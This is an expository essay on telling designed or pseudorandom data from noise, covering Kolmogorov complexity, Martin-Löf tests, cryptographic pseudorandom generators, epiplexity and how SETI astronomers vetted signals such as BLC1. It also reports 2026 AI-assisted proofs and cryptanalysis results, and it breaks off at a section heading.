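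The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf reached nearly the same idea by considering all possible tests. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains his definition, in which a test is a series of nested sets V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. The set Vₘ may contain at most a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of the strings of any length, and a computer must be able to list its members. For example, Vₘ could be all strings that begin with m zeros. A string that begins with 20 zeros is in V₂₀, so the test rejects it at a significance level of about one in a million. Ordinary tests also fit this form. The frequency test puts the file with 501,500 ones in V₈, because its p-value of 0.0027 lies between 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁹.

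Martin-Löf proved that a single test can do the work of all the others. Suppose a computer lists every possible test and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The universal test puts a string in its set Uₘ if, for any i, test number i puts that string in its own set at level m + i. The fraction of strings in Uₘ is then at most

2^−(m+1) + 2^−(m+2) + 2^−(m+3) + … = 2⁻ᵐ

so the universal test satisfies the definition. If test number 5 rejects a string at level 30, the universal test rejects it at level 25 or higher. The construction corrects for multiple testing across an infinite list, with a penalty for each test that depends on its place in the list. (Maurer's "universal statistical" test in the NIST suite is an ordinary test with a similar name.)

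Nearly incompressible strings pass all of Martin-Löf's tests, up to a constant for each test, and strings with a large randomness deficiency fail the universal test. Infinite sequences can be divided exactly into random and nonrandom. *Universality, optimality, and randomness deficiency* (2014) defines a sequence as Martin-Löf random if at least one level of the universal test excludes it. Such a sequence can still begin with a million zeros, so the definition guarantees nothing about the finite part that an observer sees.

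### Why nobody can run the universal test

A computer can use the universal test to detect a large deficiency, but not to rule one out. An observer can run all programs side by side, and whenever one prints x, its length is an upper limit on K(x). The limit may fall as more programs finish, and it will eventually reveal any large deficiency. But the observer can never be sure that the current limit is final, because some shorter programs will still be running and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop.

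No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

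Gregory Chaitin applied the same reasoning to proofs. Suppose a program checks every possible proof from a set of axioms until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, then prints that string. The program must contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number L. If the axioms and checker take 50,000 bits, the whole program is only slightly longer, because L can be written in few digits. For any L greater than the program's length, a successful search would again produce a contradiction. So if the axioms prove only true statements, they cannot prove that any string has a complexity above such an L.

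In this example, nobody could use those axioms to prove that any particular file has a complexity above a limit L of roughly 50,000 bits, or six kilobytes, even if the file filled a whole disk. Yet nearly all long files exceed that limit. Among strings ten bits longer than L, at least 99.9% have a complexity above L. Stronger axioms can raise the limit but not remove it.

### Structure that the common tests miss

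Evidence from tests is therefore one-sided. Finding a short program that prints a file shows that the file has structure, and others can check this by running the program. Passing tests, however many, does not show that no such program exists.

The digits of π, Shannon's example of a sequence that a machine can calculate, show that a sequence can pass tests for randomness and still have structure. Among the first million decimal digits, the rarest is 6, which appears 99,548 times, and the most common is 5, which appears 100,359 times. A chi-squared test, which combines the departures of all ten counts from 100,000, gives a p-value of 0.79, so the counts are consistent with random digits. Ordinary compression programs shorten the file only by storing each digit in fewer bits. Yet a program of a few hundred characters can print all million digits, which saves more than three million bits compared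 with storing them in that packed form.

An observer who thinks to check for π can detect it immediately if the output starts at the first digit. If the sender starts at the trillionth digit instead, the observer has to find the right place. A thousand digits from there still have a very short description, because stating the position takes only about 40 bits. A match proves nothing if its position takes as long to write as the matched digits. For example, most ten-digit telephone numbers appear somewhere in the first hundred billion digits of π, but stating where usually takes about ten digits.

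Weak random number generators provide a more practical example. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the last with one line of arithmetic:

xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m

In RANDU, a notorious linear congruential generator, every number is six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, modulo 2³¹. L'Ecuyer and Simard recorded 125 clear failures when they ran the Crush test battery on it. Every plain linear congruential generator in their results, including those with 63 bits of state, failed at least one battery.

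*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports, however, that such a generator can pass BigCrush with 88 bits of state. It still uses the same line of arithmetic, so a program of a few thousand bits could print all nine trillion bits that BigCrush reads. The randomness deficiency therefore almost equals the output's length, but the larger state makes the regularities too faint for these tests to detect.

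A distinguisher can sometimes learn a pattern that nobody built a test for. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied permuted congruential generators, which disguise the output of the rule above by shifting, combining and rotating its bits. These generators can pass BigCrush with only 49 bits of state. Tao and Barkeshli trained neural networks on smaller versions, with up to 22 bits of state, then tested them on sequences with values of a and c that were not in the training data. For the largest version, a network predicted the next number with more than 90% accuracy after about 1,000 outputs. Guessing would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts.

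The number of outputs the networks needed grew as half the square root of m. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, belongs to this family and has 128 bits of state. If the trend continued that far, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs to predict it. L'Ecuyer and Simard point out that every generator of this kind must fail some test, since it has a limited number of starting states and an observer could in principle try them all. In their view, a good generator fails only tests that are too hard to think of or too slow to run.

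## Data that only a more powerful observer can tell from noise

Cryptographers consider a generator good if no test that runs within a set limit on computing time can tell its output from noise. The output still has a pattern, which is obvious to an observer with enough computing power.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a public procedure G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer output of n bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. For every efficient distinguisher A,

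|P(A flags G(s)) − P(A flags u)| ≤ ε(k)

where s is a random seed and u is a run of n fair coin flips. The left side is the distinguisher's advantage. The limit ε(k) must be negligible, which means that as the seed gets longer it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other fraction of that kind. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. A may toss coins of its own and use notes that somebody prepared in advance, provided the notes are reasonably short and don't depend on the seed.

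The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, and even programs that nobody meant as tests. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably longer with bits from G than with real coin flips, its running time would distinguish the two, and G would not meet the definition.

G's output is far from noise by measures that ignore computing time. There are only 2ᵏ seeds, so G can produce at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible strings. The total variation distance V is therefore at least 1 − 2^(k−n), and the output has at least n − k bits of redundancy.

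### Why an unpredictable next bit is enough

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that one kind of efficient test for generators covers all the others. A generator passes every efficient test if and only if no efficient procedure can use the earlier bits of its output to predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

A procedure that predicts a bit of G's output better than chance can be used to distinguish that output from coin flips. Suppose a procedure predicts the hundredth bit correctly 60% of the time. On coin flips it would be right half the time, so an observer who flags the string whenever the prediction is correct has an advantage of 0.1. The seven-digit error-correcting code described earlier fails this test because the first four digits of each block determine the last three.

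To turn a test into a predictor, Yao's argument uses strings that are part generator output and part noise. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from G and whose other bits are coin flips, so that H₀ is pure noise and Hₙ is pure generator output. A distinguisher with advantage ε flags Hₙ more often than H₀ by ε. There are n steps between them, so at some step i the chance of a flag must rise by at least ε/n. Someone who has seen the first i − 1 bits of G's output can then predict bit i as follows:

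1. Toss a coin to choose a guess b for bit i.
2. Fill all the later positions with coin flips.
3. Run the distinguisher on the result. If it flags the string, predict b, and otherwise predict the opposite.

If b is right, the string is an example of Hᵢ, and the distinguisher flags such strings more often than the same strings with the wrong bit. A flag is therefore evidence for b, and the prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n.

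The division by n is harmless in theory, since a negligible quantity multiplied by n is still negligible, but it matters a good deal for a real file. A distinguisher with an advantage of 0.5 on million-bit strings guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.00005% of the time, and it would take trillions of predictions to detect so small an edge. An observer's failure to predict the next bit therefore does not show that no good test exists.

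### One-way functions

Nobody has proved that any generator meets the definition, but Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The best-known candidate is multiplying two large primes. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

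A pseudorandom generator G whose output is much longer than its seed is itself a one-way function. If someone could efficiently recover a seed from an output, they could test any string by trying to recover its seed and running G to check. Noise would almost always fail this test because very few strings of that length have a seed.

Building a generator from a one-way function is long work in general, but short when the function f merely shuffles the k-bit strings, so that each string is the image of exactly one other or of itself. Suppose also that b(x) is a single bit of information about x that is hard to guess from f(x). Starting with a seed s, the generator applies f again and again and outputs one bit at each stage:

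b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))), …

These bits are unpredictable when read from last to first, because even an observer who knew every later stage would have to guess b(x) from f(x), which is hard by assumption. Yao's theorem then implies that the reversed sequence passes every efficient test. Reversing a string takes almost no time, so the sequence also passes in its original order.

One-way functions are also closely connected to compression. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes a 2020 result by Rafael Pass and Yanyi Liu about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a set time. If this length is hard to compute for most strings, there is a recipe for building a one-way function. If a fast algorithm can compute it, every function is easy to invert and cryptography is impossible. The security of ciphers therefore depends on whether efficient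 observers can generally tell which strings can be produced by short, fast programs.

Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions, because a computer can efficiently check a proposed seed and so could also find one efficiently. A proof that P differs from NP might still not be enough for cryptography, because it would guarantee only that some cases of some problem are hard, while a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

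### Trying every seed

Suppose G stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Software routinely does this with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. The software encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the secret key. Each encryption yields 128 bits, so 7,813 encryptions produce the million bits.

An observer who knows G but not the seed can run G on every seed and compare the results with the file. A match shows almost beyond doubt that the file came from G, since G can produce at most one in 2^999,872 of all million-bit strings. Comparing the first 148 bits is enough, because those of a noise file would match the output of some seed less than one time in a million.

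The difficulty is that there are 2¹²⁸ seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

| Seed length | Time to try every seed at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years |
| 128 bits | 10 trillion years |

An observer who stopped searching after one year would have tried about 10⁻¹³ of the 128-bit seeds, and would have an advantage of about the same size. The definition allows a negligible advantage because a partial search always gives some advantage, so requiring exactly zero would exclude every generator.

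The table applies only to exhaustive search. A shortcut that exploited the structure of AES could be much faster, and nobody has proved that none exists. The formal definition doesn't help here, because it describes how an observer's task grows as seeds get longer, and AES has only three key lengths. For a fixed design, cryptographers instead search for attacks and estimate how much computation the best one they find would take.

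### Observers with little memory

Researchers have built generators whose security against observers with limited memory needs no unproved assumption. *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* (Hoza, 2022) describes such an observer as a read-once branching program, which reads the output once from beginning to end and is always in one of w states. Each bit determines its next state by any rule its designer chooses. An observer with S bits of memory has 2^S states. Each move can use any amount of computation, but the observer can recall an earlier bit only if it stored that bit, as the blog post *Taking Passes at NP Versus L* (2011) points out.

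Around 1990 Noam Nisan constructed a generator that passes every test of this kind with error at most ε. Its seed length is on the order of

log(wn/ε) × log n

The seed supplies one block x, several times larger than the observer's memory, and a series of simple scrambling functions h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. With one function the output is x, h₁(x). With two it is

x, h₁(x), h₂(x), h₁(h₂(x))

which is the one-function output for x followed by the one-function output for h₂(x). Each additional function doubles the length in the same way. If a block has 1,000 bits and two 1,000-bit numbers specify each function, then ten functions and the starting block take 21,000 bits and produce 1,024 blocks, or slightly more than a million bits. Halfway through any of the doublings, the observer has kept too little of the first half to notice how the second half depends on it.

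This observer lacks only memory. The scrambling functions can have the form h(x) = ax + b, in a suitable kind of arithmetic. The function h₁ relates the first block to the second and the third to the fourth. An observer with enough memory to hold all four blocks can solve for a and b, then predict the sixth block from the fifth.

The order of the bits also matters. Hoza notes that rearranging the output of Nisan's generator can stop it from fooling an observer with limited memory, whereas an observer limited only by computing time gains nothing from an easily computed rearrangement. Michael Forbes and Zander Kelley found a generator that fools memory-limited observers in any fixed reading order, but its seed is longer by a factor of log n. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, recount that Impagliazzo, Nisan and Avi Wigderson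 built a generator for observers who can move back and forth and read each bit a fixed number of times. For memory on the order of log n bits, its seed has on the order of log² n bits, much like Nisan's.

Mathematicians can prove that some simple functions are beyond any read-once observer with modest memory. One such function multiplies each bit in the first half of a string by the corresponding bit in the second half and reports whether the sum is odd. Computing it in one pass takes memory proportional to the string's length. According to Hoza, however, a short-seed generator for observers who can reread freely would require far stronger limits on what they can compute than anyone can now prove. Nisan's guarantee therefore covers a device that inspects network traffic as it passes and keeps almost nothing, but not an observer who can save the file to a disk.

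### What the proof of L = BPL supplies

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its internal models, that the classes L and BPL are equal. L contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. BPL contains those it can solve with the same amount of memory if it may also toss coins and give a wrong answer up to a third of the time. Coin tosses therefore don't let a computer with this little memory solve any more yes-or-no problems.

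Researchers had hoped to prove this by finding a generator with a shorter seed than Nisan's. If a seed on the order of log n bits were enough, a computer could run a coin-tossing program on the output from every seed and count how often the program output yes. Both the number of seeds and the memory needed would be manageable. Nisan's seed is too long for this method.

L = BPL would not automatically imply that such a generator exists. A generator must offer one list of outputs that works against every observer with little memory, while L = BPL only requires a method that takes a particular program and input and works out the answer.

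OpenAI's proof provides a method of that sort. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, explains that the method starts from the program's configuration graph, a map of all the states the program can enter on its input, with the probability of each move. The chance that the program answers yes is the solution of a large set of linear equations on this graph. The method corrects the graph in stages, splitting up large entries while at most doubling the number of active states, until the solution is easy to estimate. It uses a short random string, on the order of log n bits, to sample parts of the graph, and never expands that string into substitute coin flips for the program to read. Cheng and colleagues likewise describe the result as a deterministic simulation together with estimates of the acceptance probability.

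*Targeted Pseudorandom Generators, Simulation Advice Generators, and Derandomizing Logspace* (Hoza and Umans, 2016) studies an intermediate case, a generator that receives a description of the observer along with its seed. A sender who doesn't know who will examine the output cannot use such a generator. For ordinary generators, the web page *Break Nisan's log-squared barrier* still listed Nisan's seed length as the record in August 2026. A proof that constructs no generator does not change that record.

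### The state of the assumptions in 2026

Security against observers with limited computing time still depends on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing values for n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. The model found an algorithm whose running time Aaronson (2026) describes as growing roughly like exp(n/√log n).

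That improvement is much smaller than it may sound. With 10,000 variables, √log n is between 3 and 4, so an exponent of 10,000 falls to around 3,000, ignoring constant factors. Writing the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem would take thousands of variables to describe the cipher's internal steps, so trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would be far quicker. The new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open. Aaronson noted that P versus NP was not among the hundreds of problems OpenAI's model solved for the October release, "surely not for lack of trying".

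#### HAWK and reduced-round ciphers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in that lattice that experts had missed in two rounds of review. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours. The attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from an estimated 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

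The attack still takes exponential time, so in principle larger keys would restore the lost security. But they would remove HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency, and the designers withdrew the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

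The same model improved an attack on a version of AES-128 weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type, but it needs the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ messages a second. An observer who has only a suspicious file can't request these encryptions.

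A third result, on the cipher LEA, is closer to a practical break. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full 24-round cipher remains secure as far as anyone knows.

Weak schemes are easier to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the second tier.

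#### The lattice standards

The most recent results concern encryption standards already in wide use. A large quantum computer could factor the products of large primes, so internet companies have been moving to ML-KEM, a lattice-based method for agreeing on keys. Governments have been moving to both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, its companion for signatures. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the structured lattices behind both. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels, which is vastly more work than searching through 2¹²⁸ seeds.

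A panel of cryptographers that examined the work beforehand found no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure. Three companion papers from Anthropic support the security of lattice-based encryption. The panel expects researchers to reduce the resources the attack needs, but nobody knows whether they can reduce them enough to make it practical.

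#### Who is looking, and when

The attack on HAWK ruined the scheme by greatly reducing the computation needed to break it at practical key sizes, even though that computation still grows exponentially with key size. The attack on the lattice standards is a theoretical advance that changes nothing at practical sizes. An observer with a particular file therefore needs to know how much computation an attack takes at the key size the sender used.

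Green expects ciphers with a single shared key to resist attack better than public-key schemes, because their designers can combine many messy operations that are hard to untangle. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure so that the holder of the private key can reverse a calculation that nobody else can, and attackers can study that structure. This favours senders of hidden messages who can share a key with the receiver in advance, since they don't need a public-key scheme.

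The attacks left every ciphertext and key unchanged. Recovering the same HAWK-256 keys took 2⁶⁴ operations in the spring of 2026 and 2³⁸ by the summer, because observers had learned about a symmetry. Whether data is indistinguishable from noise therefore depends on who is observing it and when. That can change while the data sits in storage, which is why officials worry that someone could collect encrypted files today and read them in ten years.

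### Measuring what a bounded observer can learn

A secure generator's output contains nothing that an observer within the computing limit can learn. Most data has some structure that such an observer can learn and a remainder that looks random. In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed measuring the two parts separately and named the learnable part epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

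Consider all the programs that run within a given time limit and assign a probability to every possible output. Describing the data X with such a program P takes, on average,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

bits. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. The best program is the one with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays random to the observer.

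G makes a million bits from a 128-bit seed. For an observer who can't search the seeds, the best program is a very short one that treats every string as equally likely, so the data's epiplexity is close to zero and its time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can use a program that contains G. If G takes 5,000 bits to write down, the same data has an epiplexity of about 5,000 bits and an entropy of 128 bits for this observer.

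Highly repetitive computer code has little entropy and little structure to learn. A file of randomly generated passwords is nearly all entropy. A photograph of an animal has a good deal of structure to learn, but after someone shuffles its pixels, it too is nearly all entropy.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. The network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to record each new symbol, and it falls as the network learns. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss on a stream of binary digits starts at 1 bit per digit, falls steadily to 0.6 over ten million digits, then stays there. The area is half of 0.4 × 10 million, so the network has learned about 2 million bits of structure, and each digit still carries 0.6 bits that it can't predict.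 The curve would stay at 1 for the output of a secure generator, so the area would be zero.

They found from such measurements that the order of the data matters. Certain rearrangements raised the data's epiplexity and improved the trained network's performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss got worse. Shannon's entropy is the same in any order because it doesn't account for computing time.

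One-way functions show how the order of data can matter to an observer with limited computing power. Suppose a file lists pairs of 1,000-bit primes, each pair followed by its product. Each entry contains roughly 2,000 unpredictable bits, because the product can be computed from the primes. If the product comes first, an observer who can't factor it has to treat its roughly 2,000 bits as random, and about 1,000 more for the first prime, before finding the second prime by division. Reversing the order therefore adds about 1,000 bits of apparent randomness to each entry without adding any information.

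A flat loss curve shows only that one network with one training budget found no structure, which is weaker evidence than a theorem about every efficient observer. Tao and Barkeshli's networks, for instance, could predict disguised generators only when given enough of their output.

A high estimate does not imply a designer either, because a simple process with no purpose can produce this kind of structure. In the Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells changes according to a few fixed rules, and patterns appear that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the grid from its rules. A bounded observer does better by learning the types of moving pattern and how they interact, so the best program for that observer is longer than the rules that produced the data.

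## How astronomers decide that a signal is artificial

A technosignature is an observable sign of technology beyond Earth. To identify a radio signal as one, astronomers must reject two null models, one for natural sources such as stars and gas clouds and one for interference from human equipment. Nobody can fully specify either model, so astronomers rely on working criteria that each exclude some of the known alternatives.

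### What radio searches look for

Most radio searches look for power concentrated in a very narrow band of frequencies. According to *A search for technosignatures from 14 planetary systems in the Kepler field* (2018), a signal narrower than 10 Hz counts as a technosignature because no natural source emits one. The atoms and molecules in a gas cloud move at different speeds, and the Doppler effect shifts the frequency of each by a different amount, so their combined emission covers a wider range. A narrow signal also stands out from background noise. Harp, Ackermann and colleagues (2015), in *The Application of Autocorrelation SETI Search Techniques in an ATA Survey*, calculated that in their ten-minute observations, a transmitter spreading its power over 7 MHz would need 2,000 times as much power to be as noticeable as one concentrating it in 1 Hz.

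The frequency should also drift. A transmitter on a planet accelerates as the planet spins and orbits, and an acceleration a along the line of sight changes a received frequency f at a rate of

drift = f × a / c

where c is the speed of light. The Earth's own rotation can change a 1 GHz signal by about 0.1 Hz every second. Equipment that sits on the ground near the telescope moves with it and produces no drift. *Developing a Drift Rate Distribution for Technosignature Searches of Exoplanets* (2023) cites an upper limit of 200 Hz per second at 1 GHz for all known exoplanets, but searching that far takes much more computing. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) describes a search that stops at 10 Hz per second. A sender who wanted the Earth to notice might correct for the motion of its own planet, so in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey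 of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026), which looks for deliberate signals, astronomers treat low drift rates as especially interesting.

Astronomers also check that the signal disappears when the telescope points away from the target. Strong interference leaks into a radio dish from the side, so it usually shows up wherever the dish points. Astronomers therefore alternate between the target and other positions, and discard any signal that appears in both.

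Finally, the signal should persist and return. Aircraft and low satellites cross the sky quickly, so a signal that lasts for hours probably comes from something else. If it returns on another day, other telescopes can check it.

### How BLC1 passed the filters

On 29 April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded a signal near 982 MHz, now known as BLC1, while it was pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains why BLC1 deserved more study than any other signal the Breakthrough Listen project had found. The signal was less than 4 Hz wide, and its frequency drifted by about 0.03 Hz per second. The drift rate changed smoothly, as it would for a transmitter on a rotating or orbiting body. The signal appeared in five half-hour observations of the star over five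 hours. Eight of the nine comparison observations showed nothing, and the ninth contained only a faint signal that did not drift.

The comparison observations were weaker tests than usual. Each lasted five minutes instead of thirty, and most pointed at quasars, whose radio emission raises the background. Together, these would have made BLC1 look about three times fainter, but it should still have been visible.

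Sheikh and colleagues then tried to match the drift to known moving objects. A car or aircraft fast enough to cause it would not have stayed in range for five hours. The drift in signals from satellites in high orbits varied too rapidly, and the deep-space probes above the horizon were in the wrong places. The drift also didn't match the Earth's motion relative to Proxima Centauri, although the star's planets could have produced a drift of roughly that size.

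The explanation came from other frequencies in the same recording. Sheikh and colleagues searched for signals whose drift was proportional to BLC1's and began at the same moment, and found 111. The search software had already discarded all of them because they appeared in the comparison observations. On inspection, 36 had shapes very similar to BLC1's. A second search, for signals that drifted down instead of up, found 310 more, 27 of them mirror images of BLC1.

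Faulty or overloaded electronics can produce families of lookalike signals by mixing frequencies. Mixing two frequencies creates new signals at their sum and difference. If one frequency is fixed and a lower one drifts upward, the sum drifts upward and the difference drifts downward. The frequency gaps between BLC1 and three of its lookalikes were whole multiples of 2.000004 MHz, which is what a common 2 MHz clock oscillator in digital equipment would produce if it ran very slightly fast. BLC1 was therefore probably an unintended by-product of human electronics, although Sheikh and colleagues did not identify the device.

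BLC1 seemed to come from the star because its strength happened to rise and fall with the telescope's movements. That would be unlikely for any one signal, but the electronics had produced dozens of similar signals, perhaps hundreds, and the filter kept the one that matched the movements. Running many randomness tests and reporting only the worst result has the same effect.

The telescope did not detect the signal when it observed the star again in November 2020 and in April and May 2021. Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into a ten-step checklist, which includes searching archives and other frequencies for similar signals. They also recommended that two distant telescopes observe a target at the same time, since local interference would reach only one of them.

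Later searches have used the same reasoning. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes four hours of observations of an interstellar object passing through the solar system. The FAST telescope in China has several beams that point in slightly different directions, and seven signals appeared only in the beam pointed at the object. The astronomers rejected them because their frequencies matched mixing products of a clock oscillator and they drifted at the wrong rate for the object's motion.

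### Nine axes of merit

Narrowband radio is one of many proposed technosignatures. Sheikh (2019), in *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches*, suggested comparing the proposals on nine scales. The table summarizes her ratings of two kinds of search. She describes these ratings as qualitative and subjective.

| Axis | Radio and laser signals | Waste heat from huge structures |
|---|---|---|
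| Observing capability | Good with present equipment | Good, and much of the data already exists |
| Cost | Low for small projects, higher for thorough ones | Very low |
| Ancillary benefits | Limited | Many, such as finding dusty young stars |
| Detectability | Moderate | High |
| Duration | Possibly short, as transmitters need power and upkeep | Long, as structures can outlast their builders |
| Ambiguity | Almost none | Substantial, as dust looks similar |
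| Extrapolation from human technology | Little or none | Very large |
| Inevitability | Low, as someone must decide to transmit | High, if the structure exists |
| Information | Potentially large | Very little |

Ambiguity is the axis most relevant to recognizing design. It concerns whether a natural process could produce the same observation. A good score depends on current knowledge of nature, which can change. Sheikh mentions fast radio bursts, brief flashes that astronomers discovered in a range of signals they had thought was almost empty.

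A narrowband signal is much easier to tell from natural emission than heat is. But a civilisation has to choose to send a narrowband signal, whereas any civilisation that uses energy unavoidably gives off heat.

### A star that seemed to favour prime numbers

Prime numbers are a popular suggestion for a message that needs no shared language. In 2008 the physicist John Learned and colleagues proposed that a civilisation could send such a message with a pulsating star, which swells and shrinks at regular intervals. A beam of particles reaching the star at the right moment might make it pulse slightly early. A series of normal and early pulses could carry ones and zeros across the galaxy. It could also act as a beacon, a signal designed to be recognised by a receiver who does not already know it is there.

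Hippke, Learned and colleagues (2014), in *Pulsation period variations in the RRc Lyrae star KIC 5520878*, looked for a message in the lengths of the star's pulsations. They measured 4,707 pulsations in data from the Kepler space telescope. The star pulsates once every 0.269 days on average, but at times the pulsations fell into separate short and long groups. They wrote a one for each short pulsation and a zero for each long one, and saw no message in the result.

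They then calculated the autocorrelation for each gap of n pulsations. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the length of one pulsation predicts that of the pulsation n places later. Its absolute value averaged 0.51 for the 25 prime gaps up to 100 and 0.37 for the other 75. A statistical test gave 99.8% confidence that the difference was not due to chance.

The star was pulsating in two ways at once. A weaker pulsation, with a period of 0.170 days, made the peaks of the main one come earlier or later. Twelve main periods take 3.230 days and 19 of the weaker ones take 3.232 days, so the pattern of early and late peaks nearly repeats every 12 pulsations. If the match were exact, the size of the autocorrelation would depend only on the remainder after dividing n by 12:

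| Remainder | Size of autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 7 or 11 | 0.87 |
| 2, 4, 8 or 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 9 | 0 |

Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1, 5, 7 or 11 when divided by 12, because a number with any other remainder is divisible by 2 or 3. The primes therefore miss all the low values. With the measured periods, a perfectly steady second pulsation gives an average of about 0.78 for the primes up to 100 and 0.58 for the other numbers. The star's averages are lower, but in almost the same ratio.

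Hippke and colleagues modeled the star as the sum of two sine curves. After they subtracted the model's autocorrelations from the measured ones, the confidence that primes were special fell to 91.35%, which they did not consider significant. The original test, at 99.8% confidence, had ruled out only a null model in which the timing has no connection with arithmetic. Two regular pulsations are enough to create such a connection.

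### A survey of 77,596 pulsating stars

Hippke and colleagues recommended automating the search. Guillochon (2026), in *Listening to the Standard Candles*, automated it for three classes of pulsating star (Cepheids, RR Lyrae stars and β Cephei stars). The search used 97,725 light curves (records of a star's brightness over time) from two space telescopes and two ground-based sky surveys.

For each light curve, a program compared the times of the pulsations with those of a perfectly regular star. An early pulse makes all the later ones early too, so the shifts accumulate. If each 1 advances the star by 100 seconds and each 0 does nothing, the message 1011 leaves the star 100, 100, 200 and 300 seconds ahead of schedule. Each bit is the step from one value to the next, and the steps come in only two sizes, 0 and 100 seconds. Guillochon argues that every known natural mechanism produces a continuous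 range of sizes.

The program flagged a light curve if its timing showed more structure than random reorderings of the same data, usually at a significance level of one in a thousand. Pure noise would have caused flags in a few per cent of cases at most, but the program flagged 38,230 light curves, or 39%. Most stars evidently do not keep time with purely random errors, so a second set of tests looked for ordinary explanations:

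| Result of the second set of tests | Light curves |
|---|---|
| Artefact of the measurement method | 17,313 |
| Structure not independently confirmed | 5,535 |
| Known behaviour of pulsating stars | 5,525 |
| Slow random wandering | 1,981 |
| Change in the shape of the light curve | 509 |
| Telescope schedule or a multiple of the star's period | 525 |
| Tests could not be completed | 19 |
| No explanation found | 6,823 |

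Of the 6,823 unexplained light curves, only eight had timings for individual pulsations. Guillochon could explain seven of them as traces of extra pulsations. The eighth, from the RR Lyrae star TIC 10931356, has a repeating pattern in its timing but no two-level code. The other light curves averaged many pulsations together, so fewer of the tests applied to them. Most of these probably show the Blazhko effect, a slow natural variation in many RR Lyrae stars. It affects 40–50% of one subtype and only a few per cent of another, and the proportion of unexplained cases was five to nine times higher in the first subtype.

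#### Matches with well-known sequences

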